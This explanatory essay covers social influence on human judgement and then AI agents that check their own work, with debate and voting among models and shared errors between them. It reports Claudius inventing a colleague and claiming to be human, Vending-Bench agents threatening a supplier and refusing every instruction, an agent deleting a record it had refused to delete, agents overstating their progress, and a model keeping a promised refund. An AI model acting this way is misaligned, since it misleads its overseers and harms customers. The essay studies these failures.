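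The benefit didn't last once the ally changed sides. In one version, he answered correctly for six trials and then joined the majority. During those six trials, 18 of 27 subjects were completely independent. After he switched, subjects' mistakes rose abruptly, to about the level of those who had never had an ally. Mistakes rose less when he instead left the room for a supposed appointment with the dean.

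Asch's basic result has held up fairly well, though the size of the effect varies. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment in Bern and found an error rate of 33 per cent, or 25 per cent when they paid people for correct answers. They also cite a meta-analysis of 44 close replications with an average error rate of 25 per cent. Simply Psychology's *Asch Conformity Experiment* mentions a 1980 British replication that found almost no conformity, and suggests that Asch's high figures partly reflected American culture in the 1950s.

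### Twelve guesses

Asch's subjects had to speak in front of people coached to mislead them, but influence can also harm a group's judgement when everybody is honest and nobody is watching. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12, seated them in separate cubicles, and asked them questions such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. The students answered each question five times and earned money for answers within 40 per cent of the truth. After each round, they saw the group's average for some questions, everyone's estimates for others, and nothing for the rest.

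The groups' typical first guess for the murders was 174, reasonably close to the true figure of 198. (The typical guess is the geometric mean, which a few wild overestimates don't distort much.) When students could see other people's estimates, their own estimates converged, but the groups' collective error did not fall significantly, and the truth lay closer to the edge of the range of estimates than before. These students also grew more confident than those who saw no one else's estimates.

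The title suggests that influence did only harm, which isn't quite right. Lorenz and colleagues rely on a theorem about squared errors:

collective error = average individual error − diversity

If the truth is 100 and two people guess 80 and 110, their squared errors are 400 and 100, which average 250. Their mean guess, 95, has a squared error of 25. The difference, 225, is the variance of their guesses, and the same relation holds for any set of guesses. In the experiment, diversity fell sharply while collective error hardly changed, so the average individual error must have fallen. Seeing the other estimates made the typical student more accurate, as comparing notes did for the navigators, so some of the extra confidence may have been deserved.

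People who consult a group can be misled when its members have seen one another's estimates. A minister who hears twelve similar estimates will probably take them for twelve separate reasons to believe the figure, when they are closer to one. Lorenz and colleagues therefore recommend collecting people's estimates before they see anyone else's, though they admit this is hard in a society with opinion polls and newspapers.

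How much harm influence does also depends on the group's first guesses. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), which models people as randomly moving particles that attract one another, concludes that whether influence helps or hurts depends on how diverse and accurate those guesses are. Most of the Zurich students, for example, guessed too low, while a few guessed absurdly high, so the simple average they saw was far above the typical guess. For Switzerland's population density, the average was 2,644 people per square kilometre, the typical guess was 132, and the truth was 184. Seeing such averages pulled the low guesses up towards the truth, and the collective error in that condition fell slightly, by luck.

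### Communities that talk less

Zollman (2009) argues in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* that scientists would do better in some circumstances if they told one another less.

Early in the twentieth century, some doctors suspected that bacteria caused stomach ulcers. In 1954 an American specialist, Eddy Palmer, reported that he had examined tissue from more than a thousand stomachs and found no bacteria, and most researchers dropped the idea. In the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that a bacterium causes most ulcers. Palmer's result was honest, but it was widely known, and once nearly everyone believed it, hardly anyone did the work that would have exposed the mistake.

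In Zollman's computer models, scientists choose between two methods, use whichever looks better, and learn from their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with. In a simplified example with invented numbers, ten doctors each try a new drug on ten patients. The new drug cures 60 per cent of patients and the old one cures half. A doctor gives up the new drug if fewer than half of the patients she hears about recover.

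If the doctors never talk, each has a 17 per cent chance of giving up a better drug after a run of bad luck, and once she stops using it, she will never find out that it was better. If they all share their results, they have 100 patients to go on, and the chance that fewer than half recover is only 1.7 per cent. But if that happens, all ten give up the drug at once and no one is left to discover the error. If they sit in a circle and each hears only from her two neighbours, any one of them has about a 10 per cent chance of giving up, but the chance that all ten do is less than one in a thousand. Those who carry on will produce more good results, which can reach the others in time.

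The less connected community is thus more likely to reach the right answer, but it takes longer. Zollman found that stubbornness can have the same effect as poor communication, since scientists with extreme initial beliefs keep testing an idea after others would have dropped it. Either one maintains disagreement for long enough to be useful, but when both are present, the scientists in his model never reach agreement.

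*In epistemic networks, is less really more?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) shows, by varying the numbers, that his result depends heavily on them. Talking less helps only when the problem is hard, for example when there are few researchers, the experiments are small and the methods differ little. If the doctors' new drug cures 80 per cent of patients, the chance that fewer than half of a hundred recover is below one in a billion. The doctors who share everything are then practically certain to be right, and those in the circle are just slower. Since researchers seldom know in advance how hard their problem is, Rosenstock and colleagues think that less communication is generally poor advice.

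Other ways to keep an unpopular idea alive include paying one laboratory to keep testing it while sharing its results with everyone. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, compare several mechanisms and point out that whatever sustains disagreement can also delay agreement on a correct theory. For example, the doctors in the circle who had given up the better drug would keep prescribing the worse one until their neighbours' results persuaded them.

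## Do AI agents that judge their own work lose touch with the facts?

A doctor who stops using the better drug may still learn of her mistake from other doctors. An AI agent working alone must catch its own mistakes or learn of them from the results of its actions. Some agents have failed badly at this, although the most famous of them was less isolated than people tend to remember.

### The shopkeeper in the blue blazer

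In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* explains that the agent, called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, kept notes, and talked to customers on Slack. On 31 March it invented a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee called Sarah. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

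Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything. Claudius then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. Eventually it noticed that the date was 1 April. Its notes recorded a meeting at which security staff told it that, as an April Fool's joke, somebody had modified it to believe it was a person. No such meeting took place. Claudius gave this explanation to the baffled employees, went back to running the shop, and stopped claiming to be human.

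Claudius was in contact with an office full of customers throughout the episode, and several people contradicted it within a day. Their objections may have helped to end the episode, but Claudius gave up one false belief only by adopting another. Anthropic doesn't know what set the episode off or how Claudius recovered. Part of the set-up was deceptive, since Claudius had been told it was using email and had found out it was really using Slack.

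Objections to its ordinary business decisions weren't much more effective. A customer told Claudius that nobody would pay $3 for a Coke Zero next to a staff fridge with free Coke Zero, but Claudius changed nothing. Another asked why it gave Anthropic employees a 25 per cent discount when nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. It could evidently recognise a good objection, at least well enough to agree with it, but it didn't keep to the correction.

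Andon Labs had already seen worse in a simulation. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson gave agents $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day to keep. The agents had to order goods by email, stock the machine and set prices. Each task is easy, but the agents often got worse at them over a long run. The best models usually made money, but all of them had runs that went badly wrong.

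The trouble typically began when an agent read that its goods were due on a certain day, assumed they had arrived, and tried to stock the machine with goods it didn't have. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet then concluded that the business had failed and declared it closed, which the simulation didn't allow. When the simulation kept charging it the $2 fee, it tried to report a cybercrime to the FBI. According to The Decoder, it ended up rejecting every instruction, saying that the business no longer existed and the police should handle the rest. A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, wrongly decided that a supplier had cheated it and sent threats that escalated to an "ABSOLUTE FINAL ULTIMATE TOTAL QUANTUM NUCLEAR LEGAL INTERVENTION PREPARATION".

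Backlund and Petersson found no clear connection between when an agent's context window filled up and when it broke down, so running out of memory doesn't seem to explain these failures. The agents also had access to outside evidence, since they could have checked their inventory again. But they misread one piece of evidence and then interpreted everything else in light of that mistake.

### The same tests with newer models

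The shop did much better once Anthropic put newer models in charge, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then Sonnet 4.5. *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that weeks with a loss largely disappeared. By then Claudius had a proper web browser and could always see what it had paid for each item, which made it less likely to sell at a loss. One of the most effective changes was a rule that it must look up prices and delivery times before quoting them to a customer. It also had a manager, another agent built on the same model, but the manager had many of the same blind spots and may have done more harm than good. Since the model, tools and instructions all changed, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the model.

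The simulation has become harder. *AutoVend* (2026), which describes a newer test of the same kind, notes that Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned its $500 into about $8,000 on average by the end of that year. It seems to have kept track of its situation well enough to do this, but in one run it promised a customer a refund and then decided to keep the money. This was a failure of judgement, since no reasonable owner would want it, but it doesn't show that the model had lost touch with the facts.

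Researchers can't tell from a large final balance whether newer models misread their deliveries less often or just recover sooner. To find out, they have to look at what happens during a run. *AutoVend* makes the general point that people can learn little from final outcomes alone about why agents succeed or fail.

### How an early mistake becomes a fact

An agent's wrong guess at step 12 may still be in its context window at step 200, next to the results of real tool calls. The model can distinguish the guess from the results only by the wording, which may not help if the agent wrote "the delivery has arrived" rather than "the delivery should have arrived". Condensing the agent's notes makes this worse. For example, some agents in the AI Village recorded that they had verified something but not what it was.

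In 2023 Muru Zhang and colleagues showed that a model will defend mistakes that it can identify when asked about them separately. They asked models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain number is prime. The models usually answered first and explained afterwards, and they supported wrong answers with false claims, for example that 13 divides 9,677. When the researchers presented these claims to the same model in a new conversation, GPT-4 identified 87 per cent of its own false claims as wrong, and ChatGPT 67 per cent. The models did this without any new information, once the wrong answer was no longer in the context window.

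Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. Akshit Sinha and colleagues (2025) had models do a long series of simple additions and altered the record of their earlier steps. The more errors the record contained, the more likely a model was to get the next step wrong, and this happened in larger models too. This is worse than the navigator's drift in the last section, because being lost already didn't make his next error any bigger. But the effect disappeared in models that wrote out their reasoning before each answer, so long runs don't inevitably cause it.

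An agent may also fail to notice that it has succeeded. In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) asked agents to calculate an average profit from a file. Some got the right answer within a few turns but kept repeating the calculation until they reached the ten-turn limit. Yu and colleagues attribute this loop to the lack of any record of the agent's actions outside the text itself. They tested older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on only four tasks, and used a setting that makes a model always pick its most likely continuation, which probably encourages repetition. Their proposed remedy includes a program that counts repeated actions and stops the agent without needing to understand the task.

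### When a subgoal takes over

Agents usually break a large task into smaller ones, and the text about the current small task soon outweighs the original instruction. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, was supposed to sell snacks, but it eventually would do nothing except dispute a $2 fee.

There are often many good ways to do a task, so it is hard to say exactly when an agent has left it. El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, define drift as beginning at the step from which the agent's actions no longer fit any acceptable way of doing the task. Suppose an agent has to list a client's unpaid invoices. It may read them in any order, but it has drifted once it starts tidying up the invoices, because no acceptable way of listing them includes that.

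They say this can start when an agent obeys a malicious instruction hidden in a web page or an email, or when it takes a vague subgoal too far. If the agent then only read things, a developer can delete the recent part of its memory and let it try again, although it may go wrong the same way if the malicious page is still there. If it sent emails or moved money, deleting its memory won't undo that, so their system hands the case to a human as soon as a drifting agent has changed anything.

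Agents tend to drift from their goals, but some drift much more than others. Rauno Arike and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal in a simulated trading task and then exposed them to competing goals for a long time. Every model drifted to some degree, but the best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some extra support, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

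An agent can break a rule it has just stated. In another test by Yu and colleagues, someone asked an agent to delete a patient's record "just for fun". The agent refused and called the request unethical and illegal. Over the next few turns it read the database several times, and then it tried to run a program that would remove the record. The refusal was only a few turns back in the same context window, so the agent can't have lost access to it. For these models, the ability to refuse a request is apparently separate from the ability to stick to the refusal.

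The widely cited figures on "agent drift" in Rath's *Agent Drift* (2026) are projections from 847 simulated workflows, not measurements of real agents. Rath modelled how systems built on GPT-4 and two Claude models might behave. In the simulation, task success fell from 87.3 to 50.6 per cent, a relative drop of 42 per cent, and drift first became detectable after a median of 73 interactions. Rath's comparison of drifting and stable systems is also partly circular. The index used to separate the two groups includes how often humans have to intervene, and Rath then reports that the drifting systems need about three times as many interventions. Rath states openly that the study is a simulation, but the 42 per cent is easy to mistake for a measurement.

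### Marking its own work

Many agents decide for themselves whether they are making progress, but there are reasons to distrust their judgement even on a single piece of text. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that models tend to rate their own writing above others', and that the models best at recognising their own writing favour it most. This may be because a model finds its own phrasing more natural, as people often do.

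In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) tested what happens when such verdicts guide a longer piece of work. Their agent edited a small website to get more simulated visitors to sign up. A program calculated the number of sign-ups from four features of the site: whether it had a clear button to click, the size of the page, the number of steps needed to sign up, and the length of the text. The program ran on a separate network, and the researchers confirmed before every run that the agent couldn't reach it.

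Park and Choi compared three ways of deciding whether to keep an agent's changes. They ran each arrangement three times, starting from 33 sign-ups. Each run had six rounds, and in each round the agent made a change that was either kept or reversed. In the first arrangement, the decision was based on the agent's own report. In the second, a stronger model decided after reading the agent's summary, the complete files, the latest changes and its own earlier verdicts. It was instructed to reject anything not supported by evidence. In the third, the system kept a change only if measured sign-ups rose.

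The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds. In 56 per cent of them, sign-ups had fallen or stayed the same.

| Who or what decided | Unhelpful changes accepted | Helpful changes accepted | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 100% | 100% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model reading the files | 40% | 63% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Measured sign-ups | 0% | 100% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

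In one run where the agent judged its own work, it first removed needless steps and added a clear button, and sign-ups rose from 33 to 47, then 95, then 104. It then added praise from customers, an email box and a testimonial, which brought sign-ups down to 98, then 97, then 91. The agent recorded six improvements in a row.

The perfect scores in the last row follow automatically from the rule. The stronger model's poor performance is more interesting. Going by its percentages, it accepted four of ten unhelpful changes and five of eight helpful ones, and with numbers this small it may have done no better than chance. Its reasons were sensible enough, but although it could read the whole page, it couldn't see how visitors would respond. For example, it approved an attractive new opening section with a list of benefits, and sign-ups fell by 23 because the page had become too heavy.

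Park and Choi's main conclusion from the experiment is that a judge who has only the transcript can assess whether an agent's claim that sign-ups are up is plausible, but not whether it is true. To check that the set-up wasn't biased against the judge, they added a task in which the page had to meet five listed requirements, such as an email field and exactly three steps. The files now showed whether the agent had succeeded, and the same judge accepted no useless changes. When the agent judged its own work, it did no better than before, and half of the changes it approved achieved nothing.

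The experiment has serious weaknesses. It is a small pilot by two independent researchers. They also wrote the formula that made plausible changes harmful, so the judge had no way of knowing what the simulated visitors liked. They reply that real visitors are unpredictable too, and cite reports that about two-thirds of the ideas experts favour fail to help when companies test them. They also changed their main measure. Their original plan counted only accepted changes that made no difference, and by that measure all three arrangements scored zero, because the bad changes in the sign-up task made results worse. The new measure is more sensible, and they disclose the switch, but switching weakens the claim that they predicted the result.

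Measured sign-ups can also mislead. The agent once removed the step in which new users confirm their email address, and sign-ups rose by seven, which was a success by the outside measure. The judge rejected the change on the grounds that it would only let in more unverified users, and most website owners would probably agree.

Park and Choi became interested in the problem after an agent ran a real web service in a loop for six weeks. The agent approved its own work in all 57 rounds that it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed flat or at zero. It noticed the lack of progress, but because the loop rewarded new analysis, that observation also counted as progress.

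### Can a model be its own critic?

Asking a model to look for faults in its own answers can make them less accurate. In 2023 Jie Huang and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They had a model answer a question, look for problems in its answer, and then answer again. GPT-4's score on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5 per cent to 91.5 per cent after one review and to 89 per cent after two, so it replaced more right answers with wrong ones than it corrected. Some earlier studies had reported that self-correction works, but they had used the answer key to tell the model when to stop revising, so its success depended on outside evidence.

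Those results are now mostly of historical interest because developers have since trained models to criticise their own reasoning. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In training, they attempt huge numbers of problems and receive a reward for each correct final answer. Without specific instruction, they learn to check intermediate results, abandon approaches that fail and try others. This may be why Sinha and colleagues found that models that reason first are not misled by errors in the record.

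Reasoning models learned to criticize their own work during training, where their reward came from comparing their answers with correct ones. Outside evidence therefore shaped the habit, even if none is present when the model uses it. Their self-criticism probably works best on the kinds of problem where somebody could check their answers in training.

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that reasoning models criticise their own work by simulating a discussion between people with different views, and that they do better because of it. If so, a model reasoning alone would still depend on something like other people.

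Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other areas to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model of the same size built from the same base. Gemini 2.5 Pro then read the chains of thought and counted four kinds of conversational behaviour. After allowing for length, the share of problems on which the model asked and answered its own questions was 34.5 percentage points higher for R1 than for V3. The share was 21.3 points higher for shifts of perspective and 19.1 points higher for reconciling conflicting views. QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, differed even more from its ordinary counterpart. Open conflict between perspectives, the behaviour closest to an objection, was 29.3 points more common in QwQ-32B than in that counterpart. Kim and colleagues do not list conflict among the significant differences for R1, although R1 did express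 disagreement, tension and other negative reactions more often than V3.

On one chemistry problem, for example, R1 interrupted itself to correct its assumption about which compound it was dealing with. V3 worked straight through to a "reasonable estimate" that was wrong. R1 interrupted itself in this way more often on hard problems than on easy ones.

All this could be a matter of style, so Kim and colleagues also altered a model's internal activity directly. They took a smaller model that had learned to imitate R1 and broke its activity into 32,768 components, each of which tends to be active in a particular kind of text. They picked a component that is active mainly in conversations and is linked to expressions of surprise or realisation, such as "Oh!", and strengthened it while the model played a number game. For example, the player has to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, and one solution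 is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

On 1,024 such puzzles, strengthening the component raised accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, while suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8 per cent. Strengthening it also made the model question itself more and check its results against the target about six more times per puzzle. Conversation in general seems to matter much less than this one component, since strengthening a random conversational component helped only about four percentage points more than strengthening a random non-conversational one. An "Oh!" may work mainly by getting the model to look again, though in the statistical analysis extra checking and planning explain less than a quarter of the gain.

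In the final experiments, the researchers trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on the number game. They rewarded it for correct answers and, to a small extent, for the right format, but never for sounding like a conversation. Accuracy rose from almost nothing to about 58 per cent, and self-questioning and conflict between perspectives became more common. Before this kind of training, they taught some models with correct worked solutions to the same problems, written either as dialogues or as monologues. After 40 steps of further training, the models that started with dialogues solved about 38 per cent of puzzles, and those that started with monologues solved 28 per cent. With another small model, Llama-3.2-3B, the figures were 40 and 18 per cent after 150 steps. Starting with dialogues isn't essential, however, because a Qwen model that skipped the worked solutions eventually caught up with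 the one that had learned from dialogues, though by then it too had begun to question itself.

### Are the voices independent?

The voices in these chains of thought all come from the same weights and use the same context window, so calling them a "society" overstates their independence. If the model has never learned some fact about a compound, none of the voices can supply it. Their errors are so closely correlated, in the sense used in the last section, that adding voices should bring almost none of the benefit of adding judges.

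It is also debatable whether a chain of thought contains several voices at all. Gemini 2.5 Pro found them by reading unlabelled text and guessing where one speaker stopped and another began. Kim and colleagues tested it on transcripts of human debates with the names removed. It estimated the number of speakers well, and assigned 82 per cent of the words correctly when there were two speakers and 69 per cent when there were four. But those debates really did have several speakers. A mathematician who writes "but wait, that can't be right" in her notebook is still one person, and a reader who counted two would have no way of discovering the mistake. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether a chain of thought is a discussion between simulated people or one mind imagining a discussion.

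A model's written chain of thought does not always show how it reached its answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints to questions and looked at cases where a model had evidently used them. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought in only 25 per cent of those cases, and in R1's in 39 per cent.

Still, a check that isn't independent can be useful. Trouche and colleagues tricked people into judging their own arguments, and those people became more critical without learning anything new. Something similar may happen when a model writes "Wait". In the human writing it learned from, people who write this often go on to find a mistake, so the model is more likely to look for one. It can then use knowledge it already had, as GPT-4 did when it was shown its false claims in a fresh conversation.

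This kind of simulated critic is enough for the number game, because anyone can check whether the sum comes to 32. It wouldn't have helped much with the sign-up page, where the missing fact was how visitors would respond. An agent can't find that out by arguing with itself about testimonials. A debate between separate models might do better, since they may know different things.

### Company or evidence?

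None of this research shows that a model needs company. Claudius had plenty of it, and the agents in the simulation exchanged emails with suppliers. Solitary confinement harms people through effects such as loneliness, lost sleep and sensory deprivation, which have no known counterpart in a model whose weights stay the same while it works. However long an agent has been running, a new copy with an empty context window is in the same state as the agent was on its first day. Anything that has gone wrong must therefore be in the text the agent carries with it or in the things it has changed.

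A better human comparison is Michel Siffre, who stayed sane in his cave but lost track of the date without daylight. The remedies that worked for AI agents mostly gave them outside information rather than company. Claudius made fewer bad deals once it could see what its stock had cost, and the website improved most when changes were kept or dropped based on the number of sign-ups. Nobody seems to have tested the effect of company alone by comparing an agent whose companion chats but never corrects it with an identical agent that has no companion.

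Outside evidence may arrive too late or cover the wrong thing. During the second phase of the shop, an engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Anthropic reports that Claudius and its AI manager were both ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts in the United States, and they cancelled the plan at once. Claudius could have looked up the law with its web browser, but nothing in its accounts would have given it a reason to.

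## Do other AI agents catch the errors one agent misses?

Claudius's AI manager could have stopped the onion contract, but it ran on the same model and was just as ready to go ahead. Developers can also get a second opinion by having several agents debate, counting the agents' votes, or using a model from another company. Researchers have measured how well each of these methods works.

### A debate about a train ticket

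In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Yilun Du and colleagues introduced the procedure in 2023. Suppose the copies are asked what a $40 train ticket costs after its price rises by 25 per cent and then falls by 20 per cent.

1. Three agents answer without seeing one another's work. Agents A and C reason that a rise of 25 per cent and a fall of 20 per cent make a rise of 5 per cent, and answer $42. Agent B works out that 40 × 1.25 = 50 and 50 × 0.8 = 40, and answers $40.
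2. The software shows each agent the other two answers, with their reasoning, and asks it to keep or change its own.
3. A and C read B's working, notice that the 20 per cent comes off $50 rather than $40, and change their answers to $40. B keeps its answer.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, the software takes the majority answer, which is now $40.

A vote after the first step would have given the wrong answer, $42, so the debate corrected the majority's error. B could just as easily have decided that two agents are more likely to be right than one and switched to $42.

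### Debate against voting

Du and colleagues reported that debate made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more accurate than a single model at arithmetic, factual questions and short biographies. But three agents debating for three rounds produce nine answers, so any advantage over one agent answering once could come from the arguments or just from the extra attempts.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared several forms of debate with a majority vote over the agents' first answers. Five copies of a small model answered questions from seven tests, on subjects such as arithmetic, medicine and common sense. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1 per cent alone, 73.8 per cent with the best form of debate and 76.9 per cent with voting. For Llama 3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0, 69.9 and 72.4 per cent. Voting also took much less computation, because each agent answered only once and didn't read the others' answers.

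The biggest gap between voting and debate was in arithmetic. Five copies of Qwen scored 99 per cent by voting, but only 67 to 76 per cent after debates in which each agent read all the others' answers. Those debates did worse than a single copy on its own, which scored 81 per cent. Debate beat voting in some cases, for example by a point or two when Qwen answered medical questions. With a larger version of Qwen, tried on two of the tests, the best debates and the vote scored about the same.

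Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, compared three agents debating for three rounds with a vote over nine independent answers from the same model, so each method produced nine answers. They repeated this with 23 small models. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

| Task | One answer | Debate | Vote over nine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
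| School mathematics | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| Academic questions | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Common-sense questions | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |
| Average | 80.4 | 84.4 | 84.8 |

Only the difference on common-sense questions is too large to explain by chance. Debate also used 3.4 times as many tokens, because the agents had to read one another's answers in every round.

Debate looked worse than this at first because some of the models write such long chains of reasoning that the transcripts had filled their context windows by the last round. The agents then returned nothing, which counted as a wrong answer. With larger windows, a 1.8-point deficit against voting almost disappeared.

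Both comparisons used fairly small models, partly because the best models already get nearly all such questions right, so debate has little room to improve their results. Stronger models might make better use of one another's arguments on harder problems.

### Why talking adds so little

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. Each agent is like an urn containing six balls marked "right" and four marked "wrong". The agent answers by drawing a ball and putting it back, so it is right 60 per cent of the time. After five such agents answer, each adds a matching ball to its urn for every answer, including its own.

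On average three of the five answers are right, so an urn with 6 right balls out of 10 becomes one with 9 out of 15, which is still 60 per cent. If all five answers are right in a particular debate, the share rises to 11 out of 15, or 73 per cent. If only one is right, it falls to 7 out of 15, or 47 per cent. These gains and losses cancel out on average, however many rounds the agents go through, and mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

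A majority vote on the first five answers does better, and is right 68.3 per cent of the time. If the agents exchange answers once and then vote on new ones, the majority is right only 67.5 per cent of the time, because they have all seen the same answers and are more likely to be wrong together.

The urn model leaves out the reasons agents give for their answers, which other agents read and sometimes find convincing. Ferreira and colleagues found that agents switched from a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6 per cent of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0 per cent. The urn model predicts no difference between these rates. Nearly all of the benefit came from the first exchange.

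Many such corrections don't affect the result, because two agents were already right and would have outvoted the third. Debate beats a vote over the same first answers only if it overturns more wrong majorities than right ones. Teams of identical models overturned 43 per cent of their wrong first-round majorities. But the rival method takes the same effort and collects six more independent answers, which can also overturn a wrong majority among the first three.

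An exchange between agents raises expected accuracy only if right answers are more persuasive or more lasting than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues demonstrated this by using the answer key to stop any agent from changing its answer once it was right. Qwen's average accuracy after five rounds rose from 70.8 to 82.9 per cent, well above voting. They also tried two rules that nudged agents towards the majority's answer without using the key, but these raised the average only to about 75 or 76 per cent, slightly below a plain vote.

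Agents in a real debate have no answer key, so they need another way to tell which answer is right. B's working can provide one in the ticket problem because anyone who reads it can check it, as with the card puzzle that human groups solve so well. A test result or a fact that only one agent knows might also help if the others give it enough weight, but they may not. *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams*, in Science News, reports that James Zou of Stanford University has found that agents who know that one of them is an expert still look for a compromise instead of deferring to the expert.

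### Do different models make different mistakes?

Giving copies of a model different personalities doesn't make them independent. When Ferreira and colleagues assigned personalities such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles, average accuracy in debates fell from 84.4 to 81.9 per cent. Models from different companies seem more promising because their training differs, not just their instructions.

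When two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when both models in a pair were wrong on one public leaderboard, their answers matched 60 per cent of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would produce a match a third of the time. On another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the wrong answers matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent expected from random choice.

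However, models can choose the same wrong answer more often than random choice would predict simply because some wrong options are much more tempting than others, to people as well as to models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) accounts for this by using other models' errors to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were. On average, the 38 models studied still shared more errors than these estimates would predict.

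Voting corrects fewer errors when models make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test in which models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. At least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a vote among them was right on only 84.3 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

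Kim, Garg and colleagues found that the more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched, even if different companies had built them. Shashwat Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025 using a different measure.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had newer models judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were right about 92 per cent of the time on average. If their errors had been independent, a majority of the three would have been right 98.2 per cent of the time, but it was right 93.3 per cent of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so by the formula for correlated judges, the three were worth about 1.4 independent ones. The errors of five smaller models had a correlation of only 0.20.

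Errors in the answer key may explain part of this trend. When the key is wrong, models that answer correctly all appear to make the same mistake, and as models improve, such questions make up a larger share of their apparent errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) mentions a question for which the key gives B but all four models tested answered D. When judges disagree with the key only 8 per cent of the time, a few wrong entries could noticeably raise the correlation.

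Some studies find less overlap among the best models. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), a test of common sense, the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.7, had the failures least like other models'. But the study measures the share of two models' failures that they have in common, and models that fail most questions are bound to share many. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of a Claude and a Gemini model, the two best in a test of 62 questions. By contrast, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini when they forecast events. It cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people, but those figures come from other research, and an event that surprises everyone will make the errors of any group of forecasters correlate.

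So a developer can't assume that a model from another company will make different mistakes, and would do better to measure how much the models' mistakes overlap on her own kind of task. Tieman and Markou propose a shortcut that doesn't require an answer key. They collected each model's replies to 100 open-ended prompts and ran them through a compression program, which shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns. If two models' replies compress much better together than separately, the models share writing habits. After adjusting for how often each character appears, they found that the pairs with the least in common showed about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers in ten unrelated tests as the pairs with the most in common. Differences in what the replies meant showed no such pattern. Nobody has yet shown that choosing models this way makes a team more accurate.

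A more independent panel can also be less accurate. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of the leading models they tested had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the smaller ones. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised it from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. The larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the three leading models from different companies on their own.

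### Judges that favour their own answers

Shared errors also make a model a lenient judge of similar models. This bias is separate from a model's preference for its own writing. For example, a judge that mistakes Sydney for the capital of Australia will mark "Sydney" as correct and "Canberra" as wrong, even if it is impartial.

Kim, Garg and colleagues measured this by using one model's answers as the key for marking the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it gave them credit for errors it shared, and it often overrated models from its own company the most. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had missed. Hiding which model wrote each answer, or rewriting every answer in the same style, would therefore not solve the problem.

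### Four kinds of checker

A developer can have a model check its own work in the same conversation, have it check in a fresh conversation, ask a different model, or use a checker that can run tests or look things up. No experiment seems to have compared all four on the same work.

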